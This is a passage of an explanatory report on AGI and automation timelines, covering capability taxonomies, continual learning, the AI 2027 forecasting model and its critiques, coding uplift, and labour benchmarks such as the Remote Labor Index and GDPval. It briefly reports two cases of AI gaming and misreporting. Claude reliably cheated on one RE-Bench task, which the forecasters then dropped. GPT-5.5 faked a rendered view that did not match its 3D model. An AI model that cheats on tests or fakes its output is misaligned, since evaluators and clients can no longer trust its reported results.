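A model with full marks in the four cognitive domains but none for sensing and movement would score 50%. With equal weights for all five domains, it would score 80%. Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct nothing for its lack of movement. Leaving out movement suits a forecast of remote work better than one of broad automation, which includes much physical work.

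Google DeepMind published its own taxonomy in March 2026, also with ten abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. The company proposes comparing a system's performance on each with that of a broad sample of adults.

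The two lists are the same length but overlap less than one might expect. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, none of which has its own entry in DeepMind's taxonomy. That taxonomy does have entries for planning and understanding other people, which Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat as separate domains. A forecaster who counted gaps with DeepMind's list would therefore probably conclude that the same models had further to go.

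### Human tests for machines

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory groups abilities by how they vary among people, and these groupings may not hold for machines. An adult who can solve hard mathematical problems can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, so a psychologist who tests the first ability can largely assume the second. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, a combination that almost never occurs in healthy people.

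Working memory is also hard to assess. People can hold about seven items in mind, as Hassabis told Y Combinator, while some models can take in a million tokens at once. He considers this *context window*, the text a model can use at one time, roughly equivalent to human working memory. But GPT-5 scored only four out of ten for working memory, so the tests evidently measure more than capacity. Both judgements are defensible, but they lead to different lists of what AI lacks.

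Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only available example of general intelligence, so any test has to start with them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, finds another advantage, which is that psychologists fixed the categories before anyone applied them to AI. A developer therefore can't declare success by picking the domains in which its model does well. That is a strength in a field where people have often revised their lists after seeing the results.

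The definition has two weaknesses, according to the same assessment. First, it treats breadth as covering many domains, which a system can do without being able to transfer what it knows to unfamiliar conditions. Second, it leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't say whether performing well when prompted is enough. This second omission is serious for broad automation, because an employee who did excellent work only when given exact instructions for each step would need a full-time supervisor. Agency was also one of the three competences Besiroglu thought might still be missing.

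Reynolds objects to testing a system once in each domain and adding up the results. In his view, general intelligence is a cluster of abilities that support one another and stay together under strain, so a test should also check whether they last from one session to the next. GPT-5 could do well in the first session of such a test, but it would start the second without anything it learned in the first.

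### Continual learning

Hassabis and Hendrycks agree most clearly that AI lacks long-term memory and continual learning. Patel, who had pressed Erdil and Besiroglu to defend their long forecasts, came to think in June 2025 that this gap was the main reason to expect a delay. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and writing with him. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks and thought the problem was that they didn't improve. He argued that people are useful mostly because they build up background knowledge, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work.

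He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student plays badly, the teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

The benefits of learning on the job build up slowly, so short tests can easily miss them. Suppose a new employee makes 20 mistakes in the first month and each month after that makes half as many as the month before, while an AI makes ten every month. After two months the employee has made 30 mistakes and the AI 20, so the AI looks like the better choice. After four months the employee has made fewer, 37.5 against 40, and after a year the totals are about 40 and 120. A benchmark whose longest task takes a day would end long before the employee overtakes the AI.

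Patel estimated informally that if progress stopped with the models of mid-2025, they would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, however cleverly companies used them. Models have since improved without learning continually. The agents that completed months of programming work in 2026 started each project with no knowledge of it. But programming may be a favourable case, because the code contains most of the information an agent needs, whereas an editor's sense of what the audience likes may not be written down anywhere.

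Developers have three main ways to give a model memory. They can keep earlier material in the context window, save notes outside the model and retrieve them when needed, or change the model's parameters.

The simplest way to give a model memory is to use its context window, but Hassabis told Y Combinator that he doesn't think this will be enough. A million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video if the system records everything. At that rate, an eight-hour working day takes 24 million tokens, and a month of 20 such days takes 480 million. Even with an unlimited window, the model would still have to find the relevant moment each time it made a decision, and that search takes computation. He said models currently store everything, including unimportant and mistaken information.

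Notes avoid some of this, since a model can choose what to write down. Hassabis's interviewer mentioned agents that go through "dream cycles" at night, roughly imitating how the sleeping brain replays the day. He described the arrangement as held together with duct tape, and Hassabis agreed. Even so, better memory features were enough to bring GPT-6 Astra close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, without any change to its parameters. Those games are short, so the result shows that a model can use its own notes over hundreds of moves, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would work over months.

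Changing the parameters would come closest to how people learn, but it is the hardest option. A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different skills, so training it on new material can damage what it already knew, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. DeepMind's Atari program DQN dealt with a version of this in 2013 by storing past experiences and mixing them with new ones during training. Hassabis, who studied memory for his doctorate in neuroscience, says DeepMind borrowed the idea from the brain. AlphaZero also kept building on what it had learned. But both programs only had to learn games, and Hassabis says it remains to be seen whether such methods will work in the real world.

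A company that sells a model to millions of people also can't easily keep separate parameters for each customer. If it trains a single shared model on everyone's work, one customer's secrets may appear in another's answers. And a model that changes every day could fail safety tests it passed a few days earlier.

AI products in 2026 have mostly worked around the lack of continual learning. In January Google released Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's own data. Hassabis called it "the first baby steps" and told Kantrowitz that he wanted a deeper technique that would change the model itself over time, which he said nobody had worked out. In April he still described continual learning as unsolved. By October he was predicting an earlier date for AGI, but he did not claim that anyone had solved continual learning since April.

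The more that notes can replace learning, the less this will delay broad automation. Notes may already be enough for a customer-service job whose background knowledge fits in a handbook. People master other jobs only by doing them, and Patel guessed in 2025 that AI would take until about 2032 to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

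## Listing the gaps between coding benchmarks and an automated programmer

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development care more about programming than about any other job. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a leading AI company automates its programming in early 2027 and superintelligence arrives the same year. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) argue for that date in *Timelines Forecast*. Their preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with the date AI masters a particular benchmark and adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out.

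Listing the gaps is another way of counting missing competences, but the forecaster estimates separately how many months each one will take. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to assume that they are all equally hard, or that the next advance will take the average interval between past ones.

### The seven gaps

The endpoint is a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task in AI research far faster and more cheaply than the people who do it now. The definition requires that a company with 100 research engineers could run 3,000 copies of the AI on 5% of its computing power, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI does not have to decide which experiments are worth running.

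The benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, such as speeding up the code that trains a model. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 by making many attempts and keeping the best. Lifland and Jurkovic count the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they think the best human would average. They dropped two of the seven tasks, one because models could pass it by luck and the other because Claude reliably cheated on it.

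A model at that level would still do short, tidy tasks in small programs, with an automatic score to guide it. The forecast lists seven gaps between such a model and a superhuman coder. Each milestone includes the ones before it, so AI has to reach them in order. The table gives the median estimates of Lifland, Jurkovic and forecasters from FutureSearch, in months of progress at 2024's pace.

| Gap | Milestone | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
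|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Completes month-long projects 80% of the time, given clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Does so in files totalling over 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Does so from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handles several programs that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
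| Specialisation | Works on the real projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Becomes cheap and fast enough to meet the definition | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Covers whatever the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Most of these figures are guesses with some arithmetic behind them, and their ranges are very wide. For feedback loops, Lifland first estimated that AI would need 1 to 18 months to stop depending on scored retries. He multiplied that range by two to ten, because scored retries are only part of the problem, and then by 10–50%, because earlier milestones would already have solved much of it. A chatbot combined the three ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, with a geometric midpoint of six months. FutureSearch's estimate is three times as long, partly because an AI without clear feedback would need to remember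 and weigh the changing aims of dozens of colleagues.

### One path to a date

Lifland's median for the saturation of RE-Bench was close to the end of 2026. If AI then had to cross 42.5 months' worth of gaps at the pace of 2024, it would become a superhuman coder in July 2030. But the forecast assumes that each milestone makes AI more useful to the people developing it, so the pace rises along the way:

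*Pace = ½ × (1 + a × (b/a)^x)*

Here x is the share of the total gap that AI has crossed, a is the speed of research on better methods when AI saturates RE-Bench, and b is that speed once a superhuman coder exists. Both speeds are relative to research without AI's help. The formula averages research speed with 1 because half of AI progress is assumed to come from growth in compute, which better programmers do not accelerate. Lifland's medians are about 1.17 for a and 8.5 for b, so the pace of AI progress rises from 1.09 to 4.75 times that of 2024.

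At this rising pace, the 42.5 months shrink to just under 22. The time-horizon gap takes 13 months, and the other six gaps, which total 24.5 months in the table, take less than nine. The last gap shrinks from five and a half months to less than six weeks. That brings the date to October 2028, or September if the company has the system about five weeks before releasing it to the public, as Lifland expects.

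The full simulation draws every number from a range instead of using the medians. Its median date was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All of them chose dates one or two years later to account for factors outside the model.

The scenario's dates were therefore earlier than most of the forecasts behind it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028, partly because of the model.

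### What the list leaves out

The method measures all seven gaps in months of ordinary progress, so it assumes that developers can close them without a new insight, by continuing what they were already doing with growing help from AI. Kokotajlo has since named continual learning and learning from less data as the two most plausible limits of current systems, but he doubts that AI research needs either. He argues that larger versions of existing systems might automate nearly all of it, and that AI would then help find whatever new paradigm was still missing. In that case, Hassabis's one or two breakthroughs would come after the automated programmer and delay it very little.

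The list may also be too short. *Comments on AI 2027* discusses Erdil's worry that new gaps appear once AI has crossed the listed ones. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding, although it concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* broadly accepts the date for RE-Bench but argues that an AI could saturate the benchmark and still be very far from a superhuman coder in production.

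Lifland's version allows 5.5 months for such surprises in its "other" category. If they instead added as much work as the whole list contains, the path above would take 43 months rather than 22 and end in mid-2030. It would end later still in the full model, because that model assumes growth in compute slows from 2029.

Feedback loops, at least, seem to belong on the list, and perhaps should have a larger number, because AI did much better in 2026 on software with tests than on work that needed judgement.

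### A critique of the model

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. After examining the code as well as the text, titotal found that the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation hardly used the benchmark. The forecast document shows a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which reaches 1.5 in 2026, but the simulation instead uses dates that the forecasters chose themselves. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve also depends on an assumed maximum score of about 2. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the fit implied that AI had almost stopped improving.

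A second objection concerns the shape of the trend in time horizons. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40–45% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for any number of doublings is:

*4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months*

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, whatever its starting point. When one reader changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simpler of the two models, which only extends this trend, still gave a median of 2035. The curve affects only the first gap in the other model, benchmarks and gaps, so it distorts that forecast less.

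The assumed help from AI matters more. titotal found that removing it delayed Lifland's median by four years. Run backwards, the same equation implied that AI progress was already 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made research on methods only 3–30% faster. No one could check the gaps themselves, because they were guesses about technology that did not exist yet.

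Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the critique had found real mistakes, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output, dropped one argument for the accelerating curve, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. They defended the assumed maximum score, arguing that a fit that levels off at 0.5 makes no sense when the benchmark's own reference solutions score 1. They also defended using judgement where no data exists, and called the model the "least bad" one available.

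*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* takes a position between the two and finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. But the complaint about checking applies even under a looser standard, because the AI 2027 authors acknowledged that they could not test much of the model against evidence. Its output is better read as a careful statement of their beliefs than as a measurement, though the dates could still be right. The critic titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast and drew six curves through the same time-horizon data, which put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

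Lifland had meanwhile revised the model himself. The May 2025 version moved his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030, mostly because it accounted for research getting harder as it advances.

### The model that replaced it

AI Futures Project's new model, the *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), no longer has a list of gaps. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons until it reaches a length that the forecaster considers long enough to replace a company's programmers. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, for help from AI, and for the possibility that long tasks become progressively easier to master. One guess about the required horizon now covers everything that the seven gaps had covered separately.

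The new model has three stages. The first ends with an *automated coder*, a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has reached it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

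With Lifland's median settings, the new model dated the superhuman coder to December 2031. The older time-horizon model, in the accelerating version that is easiest to compare with it, had given January 2027. AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

- less help from AI before programming is fully automated (about two years)
- slower growth in computing power and staff (about one year)
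- the need for computing power to run experiments (about one year)
- other new estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend (about one year)

The largest change corrects the assumption that brought the old model's date forward the most. The old model treated a doubling of research speed as a permanent doubling of the rate of progress. Suppose instead that a laboratory has ten years of research behind it and makes one step of progress each time it doubles its total research effort. Without AI, the next step would take another ten years. If AI doubles the laboratory's speed, that step takes five years, but the one after it takes ten. AI has to keep getting more helpful just to stop the intervals from lengthening.

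Newspapers covered the revision as a delay. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. But by April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

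Most of that change came from faster growth in time horizons. Both men had thought the horizon doubled every five and a half months, but after newer results from METR, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to four months and Lifland changed his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threefold reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at his new rate. METR had measured nothing about what an automated coder needs, so this part of the forecast still depends on judgement.

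### Extending the speed-up itself

The latest revision, in August 2026, tries to get around the problem of choosing a time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) prefers to extend *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

*Months remaining = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))*

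Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The difference from 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other estimates mentioned in the update give quite different dates:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated coder, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
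| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | April 2030 |

The forecasters also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The methods based on revenue, uplift and time horizons all gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo takes this agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, since the same people chose the settings for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the uplift method before choosing his settings for it.

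In another check, AI Futures Project compares events with the scenario in *AI 2027* and calculates that progress has been 70–90% as fast as predicted. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

Overall, the authors' forecasts moved slightly earlier in August. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster who joined the update, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All the forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown by a government or company would make the real date later.

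The update did not account for GPT-6 Astra, because the forecasting model already includes a stronger system every few months. It also left Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates about as far apart as before, which Lifland called "somewhat concerning". They share a model and most of their evidence, so the gap of about two years in April came largely from judging the same facts differently.

### Whether AI is shortening the intervals

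Most ways of counting breakthroughs assume that future intervals between breakthroughs will resemble past ones. This method predicts that the intervals will shrink as AI takes over research, so the evidence that AI is speeding up research matters more than the exact list of gaps.

The largest estimates of coding uplift come from Anthropic's employees, who reported a median of 1.25 in September 2025 and an average of 4 in April 2026. These self-reported figures are not directly comparable, because the first survey covered 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding agent and the second used a geometric mean instead of a median. METR's study of programmers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. AI Futures Project also cites a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher,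 of a 1.7 uplift for all labour in AI research.

Even past uplift is uncertain. AI Futures Project's estimate of uplift in late 2025 was about the same as its earlier estimate for early 2025. Forecasters who extrapolate uplift need to know its current level and growth rate, but they can't measure either well.

AI progress also speeds up by much less than programming does. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, AI makes researchers 50% more productive, but research on methods speeds up by perhaps 15% because experiments still have to wait for computing power. If methods account for half of AI progress, overall progress speeds up by 7.5%.

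Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's share of its research. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still does this work under human supervision. The figure is self-reported, with ratings made by Anthropic's own models, and it measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, all the work would take 74% as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast.

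Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published the same month, reports no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is compatible with that finding, since its range extended well below two. Together, these figures support a real acceleration at one company, but they don't show that it will continue to build on itself.

That depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Suppose AI has replaced all human researchers and takes 12 months to double the speed of research. If each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, roughly what the *AI 2027* model assumed, the next two take 8.4 and 5.9 months, and any number of doublings fits into 40 months in total. If each takes 1.2 times as long, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and research keeps speeding up, but more and more slowly.

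The second ratio is the median in AI Futures Project's newer model when only research taste improves. In 38% of its simulations, the doublings get faster instead. Growth in computing power would add to progress in either case. But titotal and Erdil doubt that better software alone can accelerate research very far.

### From an automated coder to other work

An automated coder would fully automate one occupation at one kind of company. *AI 2027* treats this as the decisive step because programmers at AI companies help build the systems that would learn every other job. But the next stage requires research taste, which the seven gaps do not cover. Halstead cites preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste whose answers can be checked. At OpenAI, however, most of the key ideas still come from people.

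The milestone closest to broad automation in the model is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In December, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence, a higher bar, would arrive within three years of an automated coder, so he expected most of the progress after an automated coder to be quick. AI Futures Project calls its conversion from skill at AI research to general ability very rough, and no list of gaps supports it.

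The seven gaps would look different in other occupations. Nursing has no equivalent of the tests used to check a program, and learning the habits of a particular ward could take far longer than the 1.7 months that Lifland allowed for specialisation. AI researchers might find general methods that close such gaps in many occupations at once, but this is an assumption in the model, which has no separate estimate for each job.

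## Estimating the distance from jobs, tasks and revenue

Economists who study automation usually divide every occupation in the labour market into tasks, judge which tasks a machine could do, and add up the results. Other forecasters estimate how much money AI would earn if it did the work. Both methods measure the distance to broad automation in terms of paid work, whereas a count of capabilities doesn't show how much of the economy each one is worth.

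### Dividing occupations into tasks

American studies generally use O\*NET, a government database of what people do in each occupation. It groups tasks under 2,087 detailed work activities and rates every occupation on 35 skills, according to *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026).

The best-known forecast of this kind is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical model then extended those judgements to 702 occupations, according to how much each one depended on three abilities that Frey and Osborne saw as bottlenecks for computers:

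- perception and manipulation, such as handling small objects or working in a cramped space
- creative intelligence, such as originality or skill in the fine arts
- social intelligence, such as negotiating, persuading or caring for people

Frey and Osborne's model put 47% of American employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what would become technically possible and did not predict how many people would lose their jobs.

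Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses Frey and Osborne's paper as an example of forecasters assuming that future AI will resemble the AI of their own day. Frey and Osborne wrote that a computer's abilities depend on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency, but language models now summarise contracts without anyone writing rules for the task. They did expect machine learning to take over some non-routine work, such as driving. Creative intelligence has proved less of a bottleneck than they expected. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that when AI agents first attempted real freelance projects in 2025, their few successes included logos, advertisements and sound effects. The manipulation bottleneck has held up better. Social intelligence is harder to judge, since a chatbot can hold a sympathetic conversation but can't help a patient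 out of bed.

Economists still make estimates this way. Erdil reconstructs one by Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.7% to output over ten years:

*Productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × gain on each task*

Acemoglu used estimates from earlier studies that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automating 23% of those tasks would be worth the cost. He assumed that AI cuts the labour cost of such a task by 30%. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the task becomes 15% cheaper, which is a productivity gain of 17.6%. The overall productivity gain is therefore 0.20 × 0.23 × 17.6%, or roughly 0.8%.

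Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a slightly better language model, but objects that the first two numbers describe the AI of 2023 and 2024. If AI could do half of all tasks and 60% of those were worth automating, the same formula would give 5.3%. He points to a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. A ten-year forecast based on that table would have missed most of what AI is now used for.

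### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take four hours of a 40-hour week, and AI takes over some of them at negligible cost. The worker can spend the time saved on the remaining tasks for other customers, so output per worker rises as follows:

*Output per worker = 1 / share of the original time that still needs a person*

| Tasks automated | Output per worker |
|---|---|
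| 5 | 2 times as much |
| 8 | 5 times as much |
| 9 | 10 times as much |
| 10 | no worker needed |

If AI automates nine of a job's ten tasks, an employer needs a tenth as many workers for the same output. If lower prices lead customers to buy ten times as much, the number of workers stays the same. Either way, the job is fully automated only when AI can also do the tenth task. That task might take longer to automate than the other nine put together, so "90% of tasks" is a poor measure of how close the job is to full automation.

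In practice, the worker also has to check the AI's work. If checking takes a quarter as long as the nine tasks used to, it fills nine hours a week, and output per worker rises about threefold instead of tenfold. Skipping the checks is risky, because an AI that gets each task right 95% of the time, with independent errors, makes at least one mistake across the nine tasks 37% of the time.

The list of tasks can also change. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher gave AI agents three parts of the job and forecast when they would succeed at the first attempt:

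| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | 10% | mid-2028 |

The researcher still expected to have a job in 2029. If AI learned to prepare good questions for a podcast, for instance, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Epoch AI therefore warns, as Erdil did with his example of travel agents, that forecasts that reduce a job to one visible task will usually predict automation too early.

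### The Remote Labor Index

A test of complete projects avoids some of these problems, because the AI has to do all the parts and put them together. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 550 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

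An AI agent receives the client's brief and accompanying files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. At the launch in late 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, less than eight months later, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Fable 5 still leads the Scale Labs leaderboard, which lists no version of GPT-6.

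One way to extend this trend is to project the odds of success. A score of 2.5% means one success for every 39 failures, and 15.8% means one for about every five, so the odds improved sevenfold in eight months. If the odds kept improving at that pace, AI would complete half of the projects after another seven months and 90% after about 16.

That extrapolation is too optimistic because it rests on only two data points, and the test conditions improved between them. The early agents had $30 to spend on each project, and some had only an hour. For the latest results, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised its drafts. Fable 5 could spend $150 per project, not much less than the median freelancer charged. Some of the increase therefore came from larger budgets and better tools rather than better models.

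The selection of projects biases the score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and including it would probably have lowered the score. They also left out back-end programming, because evaluators can't easily view it in a browser. That probably made the score lower, since programming is what AI agents do best.

### GDPval

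Models score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Professionals devised the tasks, which include preparing a price quote for medical equipment and reporting on an insurance claim. Each task took them seven hours on average. Other experts compare a professional's work with a model's and choose the better one or declare a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, for a combined score of 74%.

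More recent results come from GDPval-AA, an adapted version that ranks models against one another. On the evaluations page of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, nine more than the next model. The ranking has no human baseline, so it can't show whether the best models have moved far beyond 74%. Newer models don't always score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual scale means winning 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less work on each task.

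### Why the scores are so far apart

Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, compared the two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Real freelance projects | Devised by professionals | Devised by professionals |
| Usual output | Video, images, 3D models | Short text answers | Documents and spreadsheets |
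| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Irrelevant files included | No | Yes | No |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The low scores on the Remote Labor Index have been attributed partly to the length of the projects and partly to AI's general weakness at work that isn't text. Later evidence favours the second explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. APEX-Agents also has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks but not the highest scores, although its designers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI.

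Longer tasks are harder for AI in software but, so far, not in freelance work in general. This is a problem for using METR's time horizons to forecast the automation of all remote work.

Combining parts into a whole probably matters too. If an AI produces acceptable work on 74% of separate tasks, it would complete about 5% of ten-task projects without a failure. The similarity to the 4% on the Remote Labor Index is a coincidence, because the tasks are of different kinds and failures are not independent. But the early agents often failed at putting projects together. Scale Labs found missing or unfinished parts in 36% of failed projects and inconsistencies in 15%, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

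Brand and Burnham also argue that even a perfect score on any of these benchmarks would not mean AI could replace the people who do the work. Each task starts with one complete set of instructions and ends with one set of files, but an employee has to find out what the client wants, ask questions, respond to comments and know how the company does things. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change this work as coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less of it themselves and spending more time delegating and checking.

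Checking the work is hard to automate. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built and tuned on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a view of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice that the two didn't match. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI grading is more trustworthy for comparing models than for estimating how much work they can do.

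On other benchmarks, the best model passes 45.9% of the professional workflows in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* and scores 12% on a collection of very hard tasks in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). A forecaster could pick any of these numbers as "the share of work AI can do". Trials in a real workplace are easier to interpret. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff had to do anyway, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

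### Erdil's revenue extrapolation

Measuring AI's progress by revenue avoids having to choose between benchmarks, because customers decide what AI's work is worth. In his April 2025 article on timelines, Erdil first estimated what people earn for work that AI could do remotely. Wages and other labour income make up about 60% of American output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives a world total of $30 trillion. He reduced this to $20 trillion because a smaller share of jobs in other countries can be done from home.

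He then asked when AI revenue would reach that level. He used Nvidia's revenue as a measure of the industry because the company publishes accounts every quarter and sells chips to most large AI developers. At a constant growth rate, the calculation is:

*Years remaining = ln(target revenue / present revenue) / ln(1 + annual growth)*

In April 2025 this gave seven to eight years, or 2032–2033. Erdil's own median was 20 years, because he expected growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but its growth slowed about tenfold after the dotcom boom. Nvidia's annualised revenue had also grown linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter, and extending that line would put the target centuries away. Erdil thought that too pessimistic, so he chose an assumption between constant exponential growth and linear growth, in which the growth rate falls by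 about 30% with each doubling.

For the quarter ending 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. At that rate, annual revenue would be $463 billion, and it would have to grow 43-fold to reach $20 trillion.

| Growth from October 2026 | Years to $20 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 103% a year | 5.3 | early 2032 |
| Drops immediately to 50% a year | 9.3 | early 2036 |
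| Starts at 103% and falls by 30% after each doubling | 13.8 | 2040 |
| Adds as many dollars each quarter as in the latest one | 62 | 2089 |

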